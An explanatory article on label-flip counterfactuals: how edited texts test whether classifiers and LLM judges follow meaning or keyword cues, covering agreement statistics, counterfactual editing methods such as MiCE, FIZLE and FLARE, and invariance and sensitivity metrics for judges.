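# Label-flip counterfactuals: testing whether text judges follow meaning or keywords, and how far human checks can be trusted

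## Text judges, labels and verbal cues

Text classification means giving a text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam for an email, positive or negative for a review, or sports or business for a news item. A text judge is anything that does this, whether a program trained for the task, a general language model following written instructions, or a person. Any of them can choose the right label for the wrong reason. A judge may label a football report "sports" because the report is about football, or merely because it contains the words "match" and "goal", and for most football reports the label alone does not show which. Label-flip counterfactuals are texts that researchers edit to distinguish between these two explanations.

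### Three kinds of text judge

A trained classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), lists its common uses as filtering spam, telling positive reviews from negative ones, identifying the language or author of a text, and filing research papers by subject. Filing papers is among the oldest of these uses. Naive Bayes, a simple method still taught today, was developed for it in 1961.

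A prompted language model can judge text without being trained on the task. It receives the text with plain-language instructions and returns a label or a score. When the text was written by a language model, this is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, call it the dominant way of evaluating language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: the judge scores a single answer on a scale, picks the better of two answers, or rates an answer against a reference answer. Such judges are appealing because they are cheaper and faster than human graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, notes that health researchers now use them to score responses against criteria written by experts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic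 Scenarios?* (2026) examines another new use, checking the work of research and coding agents point by point against a list of requirements.

Human readers do the same work more slowly. Some are trained coders, often graduate students, and others are crowd workers who do small paid tasks online. They write many of the labels that classifiers learn from, and researchers have long checked machines against their judgments. The three kinds of judge now do similar enough work that researchers can compare them directly. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers label texts from 14 political science studies, all with identical instructions.

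### Where labels come from

A class is one of the categories a judge can choose from, and a label is the class the judge assigns to a particular text. In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin, a judge takes an input *x* and returns one member of a fixed set of classes *Y* = {*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ}. A classifier learns how to label new texts from its training data, a collection of texts that already have labels. Developers then measure its accuracy on a separate set of labelled texts, the test data.

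The codebook, the written rules a judge is to follow, should define each class. The codebooks of Nakamura and colleagues describe the data, define the topic and categories, give rules for deciding, and fix the wording of the labels. They also assign the judge a role and ask for step-by-step reasoning. Many instructions are much less detailed. In *Truth or Twist?*, a study of label-flip counterfactuals, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked language models to sort news items using a prompt that names the data set, lists four topics and asks for only the category. The prompt has no rule for deciding whether a story about a football club's debts is sports or business.

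When several people label the same text, researchers usually treat the label that most of them chose, the majority label, as correct. Some data sets require more than a plurality. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected five labels for each of about 57,000 items and accepted a label only if at least three of the five agreed. All five agreed on 58% of the items, and about 2% had no majority. A majority label shows what most labelers chose, but they may have been wrong.

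### Three recurring tasks

Three data sets turn up again and again in research on edited texts, and Wang and colleagues use all of them.

AG News is a set of news items sorted by topic. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built it from a larger corpus of categorised articles by keeping the four biggest categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. It has 120,000 training items and 7,600 test items, divided equally among the topics. Each item consists only of a title and a short description. One item, headed "E-mail scam targets police chief", reports a police warning about phishing and is labelled science and technology.

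The task in SST-2 is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the treebank, which contains 11,855 review sentences. Three people rated each sentence, and every phrase inside it, on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-2 is the two-class version and leaves out the neutral sentences. In a typical positive sentence, the reviewer hopes that a director named Nolan is about to have a major career "as a commercial yet inventive filmmaker".

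SNLI, the corpus of Bowman and colleagues, tests natural language inference, in which a judge labels how two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, are related. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must then be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". A premise about a man inspecting a uniform contradicts "The man is sleeping". Readers disagreed about a third pair, whose premise describes a smiling woman in a costume holding an umbrella and whose hypothesis describes a happy woman in a fairy costume holding an umbrella. Three of the five readers chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the majority label is neutral. The corpus has about 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, one for each label, using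 existing photo captions as premises.

### Cues, and why counting them works

A cue is a word or surface feature that often occurs with one label but does not by itself make that label correct. "Awful" is a cue for a negative review, and "online pharmaceutical" is a cue for spam. But a positive review can also contain "awful", as when a critic writes that a film is never awful.

A text judge could work from only two word lists, one for sports (*match, coach, goal, league*) and one for business (*shares, profit, bank, merger*). It would count the words in a text that appear on each list and return the label with the higher count.

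| Text | Sports words | Business words | Verdict | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coach praised her side after the match. | 2 | 0 | sports | sports |
| The bank reported a record profit. | 0 | 2 | business | business |
| A late goal sent the visitors to the top of the league. | 2 | 0 | sports | sports |
| Shares rose on news of the merger. | 0 | 2 | business | business |
| Shares in the brewer rise on every match day of the league season. | 2 | 1 | sports | business |

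The judge labels the first four items correctly, although it doesn't represent what a sport or a company is. It gets the fifth wrong because that story belongs to one class but uses the vocabulary of the other. If such stories make up one item in twenty and the rest resemble the first four, the judge scores 95%. The score is high because ordinary sports reports contain sports words.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, measure how useful a single cue is. In the task they studied, a judge is given a claim and a reason and must choose which of two further statements connects them. A cue applies to an item if it occurs in only one of the two statements. Its coverage is the share of items it applies to, and its productivity is the share of those items in which the statement containing it is correct. The word "not" had 64% coverage and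 61% productivity. A judge that always picked the statement with "not", and guessed at random where the cue did not apply, would be right in 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%, of cases. This is seven points above chance and requires no understanding of the argument. With *m* possible labels, a cue helps when its productivity exceeds 1/*m*, so a program trained to maximise accuracy gains by using every such cue it can find.

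Real data sets contain thousands of cues, and models that only add them up do well. The simplest such model treats a text as a "bag of words", counting how often each word occurs and ignoring word order. The table below compares models that ignore word order with two judges that Wang and colleagues tested on unedited texts. One is BERT, a small language model trained further on each task. The other is Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 that worked from a prompt alone.

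| Task | Guessing | Order-blind word model | Trained BERT | Prompted Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 25 | 88.8 | 95.1 | 78.3 |
| SST-2 | about 50 | 81.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| SNLI | about 33 | 75.3 | 87.5 | 85.6 |

The figures for the word models are accuracies in per cent, taken from Zhang and colleagues, Socher and colleagues, and Bowman and colleagues respectively. Those for BERT and Qwen are F1 scores, a closely related measure that balances missed items against false alarms. Small differences between the columns therefore mean little, but on AG News a model that counts words beats one with 72 billion parameters by about ten points. This is probably because the word-count model was trained on 120,000 labelled items and learned how that data set separates "world" from "business", whereas the prompted model was given only the four topic names. Whatever the reason, these scores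 cannot be used to rank the judges by how well they follow meaning.

Developers can also make cues finer while still relying on counting. Negation misleads a word counter, because "I didn't like this movie" contains "like". Jurafsky and Martin describe an old remedy, which is to attach the prefix "NOT_" to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "NOT_like" becomes a separate cue for a negative review. This works quite well in practice. A related approach counts pairs of neighbouring words. Socher and colleagues found that a model of that type labelled 83.1% of ordinary review sentences correctly. When they compared positive sentences with their negations, however, it detected the reversal in only four of 21 cases (19.0%). The sample is very small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

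### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Accuracy is a special case of raw agreement, the share of texts to which two judges give the same label. It is easy to compute and easy to misread, because two judges who pay no attention to the texts will still agree some of the time. Suppose a person and a model each label 100 reviews:

| | Model: positive | Model: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: positive** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
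| **Person: negative** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 reviews, so raw agreement is 0.90. But each of them calls 90% of the reviews positive. If they handed out their labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "positive" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the reviews and both say "negative" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which already makes 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, goes beyond the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, as a fraction of the distance it could have gone:

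κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both judges had labeled half the reviews positive and half negative, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same raw agreement of 0.90 would have given a kappa of 0.80. A model that called every review positive would also agree with this person 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

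Correcting for chance agreement matters when reading published results. Norman and colleagues tested 21 language models as judges on JudgeBench, a set of paired answers in which one is objectively correct. The open model Llama 3.3 70B matched the reference label on 66.4% of items, but its kappa was only 0.283. On RewardBench, an easier set, the same model matched 89.2% of labels, with a kappa of 0.769. For the five human readers of each SNLI pair, Bowman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70, using a version of the statistic for more than two judges. Agreement was higher for contradiction (0.77) than for neutral pairs (0.60).

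Kappa corrects for agreement that comes from luck, but not for agreement that comes from shared cues. Two copies of the word-list judge above would agree on every text, including the one about the brewer's shares, and their kappa would be 1 on any mixture of sports and business stories. A judge that relies on cues will also agree with human labels wherever the cues and the correct labels occur together, and kappa doesn't correct for that either. Such overlap is not rare, even in data sets made for testing language-model judges. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets from surface form alone.

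To learn what a text judge's verdict depends on, we have to separate the words from their meaning. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but report different events, and a model that only sums over the words must treat them alike. "The striker cashed in on a late dividend" uses financial vocabulary but is about football. Ordinary test sets contain few such sentences, so a judge can get all of them wrong and lose little accuracy. We therefore need to check whether the verdict changes when the meaning changes but the cues don't, and whether it stays the same when the cues change but the meaning doesn't.

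## What a label-flip counterfactual is and how one is made

A label-flip counterfactual is an edited copy of a text in which small changes make a different label correct. The edit must change only what the new label requires, and a competent reader following the codebook must no longer choose the old label. The person or model that writes the edited text is the generator, and the one that decides whether the correct label has changed is the verifier.

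Minimal edits leave in place the cues that a judge might use instead of meaning. Suppose a data set contains many negative reviews of horror films, so the word "horror" predicts a negative label. If an editor makes one of these reviews positive and changes little else, "horror" stays in the text, and a judge that relies on it will still answer "negative". A positive review written from scratch would contain its own cues, which might let the judge label it correctly without following its meaning. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give this reason for keeping edits small.

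One common measure of an edit's size is the smallest number of words you must insert, delete or replace to turn the original into the edited text. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) divide this number by the length of the original. Gardner and colleagues let experts judge whether two texts are similar enough, without using a formula.

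### One review and three edits

An invented negative film review reads, "The acting is wooden, and I could not wait for it to end." The table gives three edited versions and the labels that two judges would choose. One judge is a keyword counter like the sports-and-business one, but with a list of praise words (*superb, brilliant, moving*) and a list of criticisms (*wooden, dull, awful*). It guesses when a text contains no listed word. The other judge is a careful reader.

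| Version | Text | Words changed | Keyword counter | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The acting is wooden, and I could not wait for it to end. | 0 | negative | negative |
| Cue insertion | Critics called the acting superb; I could not wait for it to end. | 5 | positive | negative |
| Flip without praise words | I did not want it to end. | 8 | guesses | positive |
| Half-edit | The acting is superb, and I could not wait for it to end. | 1 | positive | could defend either label |

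The cue insertion adds a word of praise, but the praise comes from the critics, and the reviewer still wants the film to be over. The flip contains no praise words. It drops the remark about the acting, which would have left the review mixed, and changes three words elsewhere so that the reviewer is now sorry to see the film end. The half-edit replaces one word, so the reviewer now likes the acting but is still impatient for the film to finish, and readers may reasonably disagree about the label. The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to whether the label has changed, although the largest edit here is the only clear flip.

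Testing whether a judge follows meaning requires the original, the cue insertion and the flip together, because no single version is enough. Both judges call the original negative. The keyword counter gets the cue insertion wrong, but a judge that called every review negative would get it right. That judge would get the flip wrong, but the keyword counter will get it right half the time by guessing. On the half-edit, "positive" could come from the counter or from a reader who cares most about acting. A judge that labels the original, the cue insertion and the flip negative, negative and positive has kept its verdict when only the cues changed and reversed it when the meaning changed. Neither the keyword counter nor the judge that always answers "negative" can produce that pattern.

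This test depends on the researcher having the correct labels. If someone mislabeled the cue insertion as a flip to "positive", the keyword counter would be marked right and the careful reader wrong.

### Correct labels and predictions

Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for an edit that changes a model's prediction, whether or not the correct label changes. As Wang and colleagues point out, these edits serve different purposes. An edit meant to explain a model has to change the model's prediction, while an edit meant as new training data has to change the correct label. An edit can do either without the other:

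| | Correct label stays | Correct label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge keeps its verdict** | right, as with a paraphrase | wrong: the judge missed the flip |
| **Judge changes its verdict** | wrong, as with an adversarial example | right, if the judge picks the new label |

A paraphrase of the film review, such as "The performances are stiff, and I kept wishing it was over", should change neither the label nor the verdict. An adversarial example also keeps its correct label, but its author writes it to make a model change its verdict. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of their own edits, which change the correct label and are written without consulting a model. The cue insertion is in effect an adversarial example for the keyword counter, but to the careful reader it is just another negative review. An edit can therefore be adversarial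 for one judge and not for another, while only the text and the codebook determine whether it is a label-flip counterfactual.

A film review in the study by Ross and colleagues shows how far a classifier's prediction can diverge from a text's label. The reviewer admired the characters and the cast's "outstanding acting abilities", and ended with a rating of 7/10. Changing only the rating, to 4/10, turned the classifier's verdict from positive to negative. This edit explains the classifier well because it reveals how heavily the classifier relies on ratings. But it is at best a partial label-flip counterfactual, because the rest of the review is still favourable.

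### Counterfactuals written by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit texts instead of labelling them. They took 2,500 film reviews from the website IMDb and asked two workers to revise each one so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. A revision took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65. The researchers read every revised review over four weeks and rejected about 2%, either because the sentiment hadn't changed or because the text was spam. The method is called counterfactual data augmentation because the edited texts can be added to the originals as training data.

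Many of the workers' edits replaced one opinion word with another. When workers turned negative reviews into positive ones, "bad", "worst" and "waste" were among the words they removed most often. Other edits kept the words of praise but undercut them. One worker changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic", and another put "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes. A text can have many label-flip counterfactuals, and two workers editing the same review usually changed different parts of it. Their edits overlapped by about 26% on average, and by 16% in the longest reviews.

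Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers, first on 1,700 original reviews and then on those reviews plus their revisions. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Trained on originals: originals | Trained on originals: revisions | Trained on both: originals | Trained on both: revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 74.9 | 47.3 | 86.1 | 91.2 |
| Support vector machine | 80.0 | 51.0 | 83.7 | 87.3 |
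| Bi-LSTM | 79.3 | 55.7 | 81.5 | 92.0 |
| ELMo | 81.9 | 66.7 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 82.2 | 88.5 | 95.1 |

Naive Bayes and the support vector machine ignore word order here, while the Bi-LSTM reads the words in sequence. ELMo and BERT were also pretrained on large amounts of other text. When trained only on the originals, the two models that ignore word order did no better than guessing on the revisions. They had learned to use words such as "romantic" and "horror", which still pointed to the old label because the workers left them in place. Training on more originals hardly helped, as the support vector machine reached only 54.3% on the revisions after training on 3,400 originals. BERT's accuracy was just five points lower on the revisions than on the originals. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT may have benefited from pretraining on text in which these cues did not hold.

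The high scores after training on both sets are easy to overrate. The support vector machine labelled 87.3% of the revisions correctly while still ignoring word order, so most revisions must contain words that indicate the new label. Edits like these stop irrelevant words, such as genre names, from predicting sentiment, but opinion words still predict it. A keyword counter with good lists could therefore label most of the revisions correctly. It would fail on texts like the flip without praise words, but the crowd workers evidently wrote few of those.

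The same study edited SNLI pairs by changing only the premise or only the hypothesis. Three further workers checked each new label, and the researchers settled any disagreements among them. BERT, trained on 500,000 original pairs, labelled 90.4% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 54.3% of pairs with an edited premise. The accuracy of a Bi-LSTM given only the hypotheses fell from 69.0% to 15.4%, well below chance. Because the hypothesis had not changed, the model kept giving the old label, which the edit had made wrong.

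Gardner and colleagues had expert researchers edit test items from ten existing data sets. In most cases, the researchers had built the data set they edited. They did not look at a model's answers while editing, because those answers could have steered the edits towards one model's weaknesses. A contrast set is a group of such edits to one original. For film reviews, they reused the reviews from Kaushik and colleagues, and three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking the edits. In one edit, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" becomes one who was "extremely amused" and felt "quite happy by the end".

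BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original film reviews to 84.2% on the experts' edits, and it labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of cases. The BERT model that Kaushik and colleagues trained on 19,000 originals fell about half as much on the crowd workers' edits, from 93.2% to 88.3%. The experts' edits were probably harder. Scores fell further on other tasks. On DROP, a set of questions about paragraphs that require arithmetic or sorting, the model's score dropped from 79.9 to 54.2.

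These drops would be weak evidence about the models if the edited texts were unclear, so Gardner and colleagues labelled samples from four of the data sets themselves. Nobody labelled their own edits. They scored 94.3% on the original film reviews and 93.9% on the edited ones. The largest gap was 6.8 points, on a reading task about who or what a pronoun refers to. The labellers were researchers on the same project, so crowd workers might have found the edits less clear. But for film reviews at least, unclear texts can't explain BERT's loss of almost ten points.

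### How MiCE searches for an edit

Editing by hand is slow, and researchers have tried to automate it. Gardner and colleagues were sceptical, because a program that can push a text across the line between two labels usually has to be able to do the labelling task already. MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, uses the classifier under study to decide when the text has crossed that line. It works in two stages, training an editor and then searching for an edit:

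1. The classifier's gradients show which words most affect its output. MiCE blanks out between 20% and 55% of the words in each training text, starting with the most influential, and puts the text's label in front. The editor, a language model, learns to fill the gaps with words that suit the label.
2. For a new text, MiCE blanks out influential words again but puts the *target* label in front. The editor then writes 15 versions for each share of blanked words that MiCE tries.
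3. The classifier scores every version. MiCE varies the share of blanked words to find a small one that works, and carries the three best versions into another round if none has succeeded.
4. The search stops when the classifier gives the target label.

MiCE changed the classifier's prediction on all 5,000 film reviews in the test while altering about 17% of the words on average. On newsgroup posts classified by topic, it changed the prediction 99% of the time.

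With the invented review, MiCE might blank out "wooden" and fill in "superb". If that changed the classifier's label to "positive", the search would stop at this half-edit, before producing "I did not want it to end". No step checks how a reader would label the result. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those of experts on 76 film reviews. MiCE changed 18% of the words and the experts changed 15%, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the experts had changed. This is acceptable in a tool for explaining classifiers, but it means that MiCE edits can't simply replace human ones.

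### FIZLE and FLARE

Large language models can edit a text from instructions alone. FIZLE, which Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation*, introduced, does this with two prompts:

1. The first prompt gives the text and its label, explains that a classifier predicted this label, and asks for a list of the words that caused it.
2. The second asks the model to rewrite the text by changing only a minimal set of the listed words, so that the label changes to a named new one.

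For the invented review, the list might contain "wooden" and perhaps "could not wait". Replacing only "wooden" again produces the half-edit.

A simpler version of FIZLE skips the list and asks for the rewrite directly. With GPT-4 as the generator, it changed the verdict of DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, on 99.6% of film reviews, 84.4% of news items and 78.0% of inference pairs. The version with the list changed slightly fewer verdicts (97.2%, 82.4% and 73.6%) but made smaller edits to the film reviews. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a general trade-off between changing the label and staying close to the original text.

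FLARE is an earlier method from the same group, described by Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2023), in *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers*. It adds a step before the word list:

1. The model lists the latent features behind the label, meaning general properties such as tone or ambiguity.
2. It lists the words in the text that are associated with those features.
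3. It changes a minimal set of those words in order to change the label. The prompt explicitly allows it to alter the meaning of the text.

One SNLI pair has a premise about a family enjoying the waves at their feet and a hypothesis about a family in a restaurant. For this pair, GPT-4 named the latent features "location discrepancy", "activity mismatch" and "context inconsistency". In the invented review, a feature such as "impatience" could lead the model to the second clause, which a search for negative words might miss.

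The extra step helped some models more than others. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, the full method changed DistilBERT's predicted label for 86.4% of film reviews, compared with 78.5% without the latent features and 59.2% without either list. With text-davinci-003, an older model, the figures were 97.2%, 95.8% and 95.4%, so the lists made almost no difference. GPT-4 with the full method reached 98.0% on film reviews, 84.8% on news and 70.4% on inference, close to its results with FIZLE.

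### Why keyword-led editing tends to insert cues

MiCE, FIZLE and FLARE all choose which words to change, then edit them. This works best when those words carry the meaning that decides the label. They often do in film reviews, and the expert who replaced "sick" with "happy" also flipped the label by changing opinion words. The topic of a news item depends more on what happened, and replacing a few nouns seldom changes that.

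Wang and colleagues give an example from AG News. The original reports that the pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 batters as the Arizona Diamondbacks beat the New York Mets 2–0. When Llama3-70B was used with FIZLE to turn this into a business story, it changed "batters" to "deals" and "innings" to "quarters", and moved the team's losing streak to "the stock market". It kept the player, the teams and the score, and Wang and colleagues note that the text is still about a baseball game. A real business story would need a different event, such as the sale of the team, and replacing words can't supply that. The edit is also supposed to be small, but describing a new event means rewriting most of the item.

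Wang and colleagues illustrate sentiment with a sentence about the director Nolan. Replacing "allows us to hope" with "dashes any hope" makes the sentence negative, even though the phrases "major career" and "inventive filmmaker" remain. An editor who looked only for positive words to replace could easily have changed those phrases and left the opening alone.

The list of words can also be wrong. FIZLE asks a language model why a classifier chose a label, but the language model can't see how the classifier works, so its answer is a guess. When *FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) tested FIZLE with Llama3-8B on AG News, the list included words that weren't in the text in 64.5% of cases. FITCF's own method instead selects words by estimating how much each one contributed to the label chosen by a trained BERT classifier. This prevents invented words, but it directs the edit to whatever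 cues BERT relies on. The same BERT then screens the example edits given to the language model, so a cue that misleads BERT can affect both steps.

The automatic check in FIZLE and FLARE has a similar weakness. If DistilBERT responds to "stock market", the altered baseball report counts as a success. The edit helps explain DistilBERT's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that the correct label has changed. Even if a stronger language model wrote better edits, a cue-driven classifier could still give them the same score as cue insertions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognised part of this problem. When they used FIZLE's language models to write test items for classifiers, they asked only for edits that kept the original label, because a flipped label would have been harder to confirm without human annotators.

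## What it means for a judge to track meaning

A text judge tracks meaning if its verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the correct label unchanged, and changes when an edit makes a different label correct. Only the part of the meaning that decides the label counts. For example, moving a football match from Leeds to Lyon changes what a news report says but not its topic, so a judge that sorts news by topic should give both versions the same label, while one that sorts by country should give them different labels.

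A judge can easily meet either condition alone without following what the text says. For example, one that calls every film review negative never changes its verdict on a paraphrase, and one that reacts to any new word will change its verdict on nearly every label-flip counterfactual.

### Invariance tests and directional tests

The two conditions come from software testing. A programmer who doesn't know the right output for a given input may still know how two outputs should be related. For example, a route planner should find the same walking distance between a station and a museum in either direction. Software engineers call these checks metamorphic tests. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted them to language in CheckList, a method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs.

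In a CheckList invariance test, the tester makes a label-preserving edit and expects the same prediction. In a directional expectation test, the edit should move the prediction in a known way. A minimum functionality test is simpler and consists of short sentences with known labels. The table gives failure rates in per cent for three commercial sentiment models, as they stood in late 2019, and for two models trained on SST-2.

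| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: swap one place name for another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Directional: add a negative phrase such as "You are lame." | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Minimum functionality: the author's opinion outweighs other people's | 45.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 38.8 | 30.0 |

The sentences in the bottom row work like the cue insertion in the invented film review. One is "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty", and its correct label is negative. BERT and RoBERTa failed 30% to 39% of these tests, although they labelled 92.7% and 94.8% of ordinary SST-2 sentences correctly.

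Invariance and directional tests don't require labelled text, because the tester only compares two predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues ran theirs on unlabelled tweets to airlines. But a model that always returns the same score passes every invariance test. It also passes the directional test in the table, which a model fails only if its sentiment score rises by more than 0.1 after someone adds a negative phrase.

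Label-flip counterfactuals are a stricter kind of directional test, which CheckList also allows, in which the tester specifies the label that the edit should produce. In one CheckList task, a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. If both ask for the population of England and the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in only one, the correct label becomes "not duplicates", and a model that still answers "duplicates" is wrong. When the researchers changed a person's name in one question of a pair, BERT failed in 35.1% of cases and RoBERTa in 30.1%.

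### Measuring invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues restated the two conditions for judges and gave each a number. Let *J*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on a text *x* under a fixed criterion, and let *T*(*x*) be the same text after an edit *T*. Then

*S* = Pr[ *J*(*T*(*x*)) = *J*(*x*) ], where *T* is a label-preserving edit,

*R* = Pr[ *J*(*T*(*x*)) ≠ *J*(*x*) ], where *T* is a truly label-changing edit.

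*S* is the judge's invariance and *R* its sensitivity, both measured in practice as proportions. If a judge keeps its verdict on 94 of 100 paraphrases, its *S* on those paraphrases is 0.94. When some originals have more edits than others, the researchers average within each original first, so that texts with many edits don't dominate the result.

Whether an edit counts towards *S* or *R* depends on its effect on the correct label, not its size. Someone therefore has to determine the correct label after each edit, and Chen and colleagues had human annotators do this.

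Chen and colleagues also say that nobody had measured sensitivity for language-model judges, which overstates the gap. Some months earlier, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, had published a tool that rewrites a response to break the grading rule and then checks whether the judge reverses its decision. The tool also paraphrases, reformats, lengthens and shortens responses to check that the decision stays the same. They ran the label-flip test on only ten items from each of two benchmarks. They also cite a 2024 benchmark by Doddapaneni and colleagues, in which evaluator models often missed edits that made an answer worse. Chen and colleagues added a formal treatment of the two numbers as a pair.

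### Why neither number limits the other

A judge's *S* puts no limit on its *R*, because the two come from different edited texts. Suppose a test has 100 paraphrases and 100 true flips, and a judge has memorised a verdict for each. The judge's designer can choose how many paraphrase verdicts match the original verdict without changing the verdicts on the flips, so any combination of *S* and *R* is possible, including *S* = 0.97 with *R* = 0.03.

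Chen and colleagues prove the same point with a randomized judge. It keeps its verdict with probability *s* on label-preserving edits and changes it with probability *r* on label-changing edits, where *s* and *r* can be any numbers from 0 to 1. This judge is only a mathematical device, because it would have to distinguish the two kinds of edit. The proof shows that the definitions allow any combination of *S* and *R*, so no number of tests showing that a judge ignores length, formatting or word order can guarantee that it detects a change of meaning. The two may still be related among real judges, since a judge that changes its verdict easily will tend to have a low *S* and a high *R*.

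Some simple judges show what the pair of numbers can and can't reveal:

| Judge | *S* | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its verdict | 1 | 0 |
| Changes its verdict after every edit | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin for each text (two labels) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the correct label | 1 | 1 |
| Always picks the wrong one of two labels | 1 | 1 |

The coin-tossing judge is the *p* = 0.5 case of a judge that ignores the text and answers "positive" with probability *p*. Such a judge gives two texts different labels with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), whatever the edit was. Its *R* is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*), and its *S* is 1 minus that amount. With *p* = 0.9, *S* is 0.82 and *R* is 0.18, so a judge that ignores the text can still have a respectable *S*.

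As the last row of the table shows, *S* and *R* measure changes in the verdict, not whether it is right. A judge that has "positive" and "negative" the wrong way round gets a perfect score on both, so researchers should also report accuracy on the unedited texts. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that rewords the judge's instructions but leaves the text unchanged, also deliberately separates stability from accuracy. A judge that gets every item wrong still receives the top stability score of 1.0 if its verdicts are the same under both wordings.

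Averaging *S* and *R* hides these differences. The judge that never moves, the judge that always moves and the coin-tosser all average 0.5. Giving *S* more weight is worse. If it counts for 80% of the score, a judge that always moves gets 0.8 without reading the text. The harmonic mean, 2*SR*/(*S* + *R*), is zero for both the judge that never moves and the judge that always does, so Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that no single number can tell a valid judge from a broken one. But the harmonic mean still hides differences in the middle of the range. It is 0.51 both for a judge with *S* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.35 and for one with *S* = 0.35 and *R* = 0.95. The first reacts to most rewordings and the second misses most changes of meaning, a difference that matters to anyone choosing between them.

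### Comparing judges at the same invariance

With many judges, a researcher can trade invariance for sensitivity. Suppose a judge scores each review from 0 to 100 for how favourable it is, and the researcher counts any score above a cutoff as a positive verdict. If the cutoff is 99, almost every review is negative both before and after any edit, so *S* is close to 1 and *R* is close to 0. A cutoff near the middle lets more verdicts change, both when an edit changes the review's meaning and when it doesn't.

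Comparing two judges at their usual cuts can therefore rank them wrongly. Suppose judge A has *S* = 0.70 and *R* = 0.60, while judge B has *S* = 0.95 and *R* = 0.40. If moving B's cut until its *S* falls to 0.70 raises its *R* to 0.75, then B detects more real changes than A at the same rate of false reactions. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can have the higher *R* and still be worse than its rival at every level of invariance. They recommend comparing whole curves, or comparing *R* at the same *S*. Medical researchers similarly use ROC curves, which plot a diagnostic test's hits against its false alarms at every threshold.

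A language model behind a commercial interface usually has no visible threshold to adjust, so the researchers asked each judge for a graded score and set the threshold themselves. They compared seven judges at thresholds where *S* was at least 0.90, and found an average *S* of 0.945 with an average *R* of only 0.319. The matching was approximate, since individual values of *S* ran from 0.906 to 0.979. It also depended on how finely each judge graded, and one of the seven had only two usable thresholds.

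### The label flip rate

Most studies of edited texts report a simpler number, the label flip rate. Wang and colleagues define it in *Truth or Twist?* as

LFR = (1/*N*) Σ 1[ *y*′ₖ ≠ *y*ₖ ]

where *N* is the number of edited texts, *y*ₖ is the correct label of the *k*th original, *y*′ₖ is the label the judge gives the edited version, and the bracket equals 1 if the two differ and 0 if they don't. If a judge gives 80 of 100 edited texts a label other than the original one, the rate is 80%.

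If a judge changes its label on 80% of edits, that is a fair result when the edits truly flip the correct label and a terrible one when they are paraphrases, which should leave the label unchanged. When the quality of the edits is unknown, the 80% may reflect either good flips or inserted cues.

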